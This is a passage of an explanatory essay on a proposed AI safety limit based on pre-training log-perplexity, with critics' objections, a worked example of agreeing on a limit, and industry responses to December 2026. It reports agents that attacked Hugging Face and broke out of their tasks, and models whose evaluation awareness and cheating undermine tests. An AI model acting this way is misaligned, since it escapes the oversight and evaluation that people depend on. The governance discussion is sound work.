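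Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate. If the test text repeats a popular myth, the model that predicts it best will repeat the myth too. This would be a strong objection to using perplexity as a measure of truthfulness, but Pachocki uses it as a sign that new abilities are coming, and a model that is wrong about many things can still write a program that breaks into a computer.

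### Abilities that the score misses

A more serious weakness is that models gain abilities after pre-training. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz says the measure misses "at least half the picture". In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman asked whether OpenAI meant to allow all later training. Davidmanheim agreed that limiting pre-training alone would be fundamentally insufficient.

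The agents that attacked Hugging Face became more prone to breaking out of their tasks during reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training and leaves the base model's log-perplexity unchanged. A limit on log-perplexity could have prevented the attack only by blocking the base model's development, and would have given no warning about what OpenAI taught the model later. Pachocki's "other measurements" would have to cover later training, but evaluation awareness and cheating have made those measurements unreliable.

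He considers the score's weak link to any useful task a smaller problem. He grants that nobody cares how well a model predicts a company's code, but he expects better scores to bring entirely new abilities.

The lowest possible score is also unknown. No model could predict every arbitrary choice programmers make, such as what to call a variable, so some error is unavoidable. If that unavoidable error is 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If it is 0.40, the same fall removes only a quarter. Pachocki, quoted in Mint, expects progress to appear slower near the minimum while smaller gains bring larger leaps in intelligence. Successive limits should therefore be closer and closer together, but developers can't work out how close without knowing the minimum.

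A developer might also cheat. Stein-Perlman thinks it would be easy to make a model's perplexity worse while barely reducing the abilities that matter. For example, a company could leave most code out of pre-training and teach the model to code afterwards. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, though he accepted that a developer could easily worsen the score on a particular data set on purpose.

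Stein-Perlman also objects that such a limit would stop models from improving while research continued. Developers might stay at 0.70 for two years, for example, while their researchers find methods that would reach 0.60. The first model after the limit ends could then skip all the values in between, and testers would lose the small steps that Barnes recommended. Anyone who stole the methods could make the same jump. Stein-Perlman would rather cap computing power or delay the deployment of new models.

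### Agreeing on a limit without agreeing on the danger

A shared limit would do little to settle how dangerous a model at 0.70 is, because the score bears only on capability, the first of the four parts of a disempowerment threat. But people can agree to stop at the limit without agreeing about the danger. Suppose Ruth thinks that crossing it now carries a 2% chance of disaster, Omar thinks the chance is 30%, and both expect a better monitor to halve the risk. Ruth considers a disaster 19 times as bad as a success is good, so she would wait for the monitor if waiting sacrificed less than a fifth of the value of a success. In that case both can sign the agreement, because Omar considers a disaster 999 times as bad and would not cross at either level of risk.

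Ruth and Omar will disagree again when the monitor arrives. Ruth's estimate is now 1%, so she wants to go ahead. Omar's is 15%, far above the 0.1% he accepts, so he wants to keep the limit. If the milestone were vague, they would not see this difference when they signed, and each could later accuse the other of breaking the agreement. They would have to negotiate the details beforehand if the milestone were precise, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour in tests run by outsiders.

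Stein-Perlman doubts that any milestone would work soon, because nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If he is right, developers who accept the limit would have to either stop indefinitely or lift the limit on weak evidence. Davidmanheim wants all training to stop until developers agree on rules. Ruth would refuse, since she could easily lose more than a fifth of the benefit to the delay.

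Her willingness to wait also depends on whether others wait, since one developer who crosses the limit can undo the benefit of the others' caution. A number would help most here, because companies that distrust one another's judgement about safety might still trust a score that an outsider had checked.

### Responses up to early December 2026

No other developer appears to have accepted a limit based on perplexity by 1 December. Two days after the essay, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) described the limit as one company's proposal and found no report of another company agreeing to it. Sam Altman supported the proposal and said discussing perplexity could help companies keep their promise in the White House Accord to set safety standards.

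Alexandr Wang of Meta also called for urgent progress on safety. He wrote in a post that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over AI that improved itself without constraint, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*, which also summarised the proposal. Pachocki has a similar worry, but the article's summary of the post does not mention Wang endorsing Pachocki's measure.

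The disclosure was more popular than the proposed limits. Ajeya Cotra of METR hoped that other companies would follow, and called perplexity a natural measure for many possible agreements. Mowshowitz urged Anthropic and Google to publish their scores, or in Anthropic's case to explain what was wrong with the measure. Nathan Calvin, whom he quotes, suspects that the parts Anthropic removed from METR's report on the company contain equivalent figures, though Calvin has no inside information.

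On 30 November Anthropic proposed a different kind of rule. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) reports that Amodei proposed a compulsory waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which developers could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. Regulators could extend it. Anthropic began its own trial with a 14-day waiting period and delayed the training of its latest model by at least six weeks.

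A waiting period doesn't require a common score or agreement about which abilities future models will have, though someone still has to decide which models are significantly more capable. It is a weaker protection than Pachocki's limit because it ends on a fixed date, whether or not researchers have learned to monitor the model. But it is easier for a company to keep to alone, since a two-week wait delays the company by only two weeks, while stopping at 0.70 would leave it falling further behind until researchers reach the milestone.
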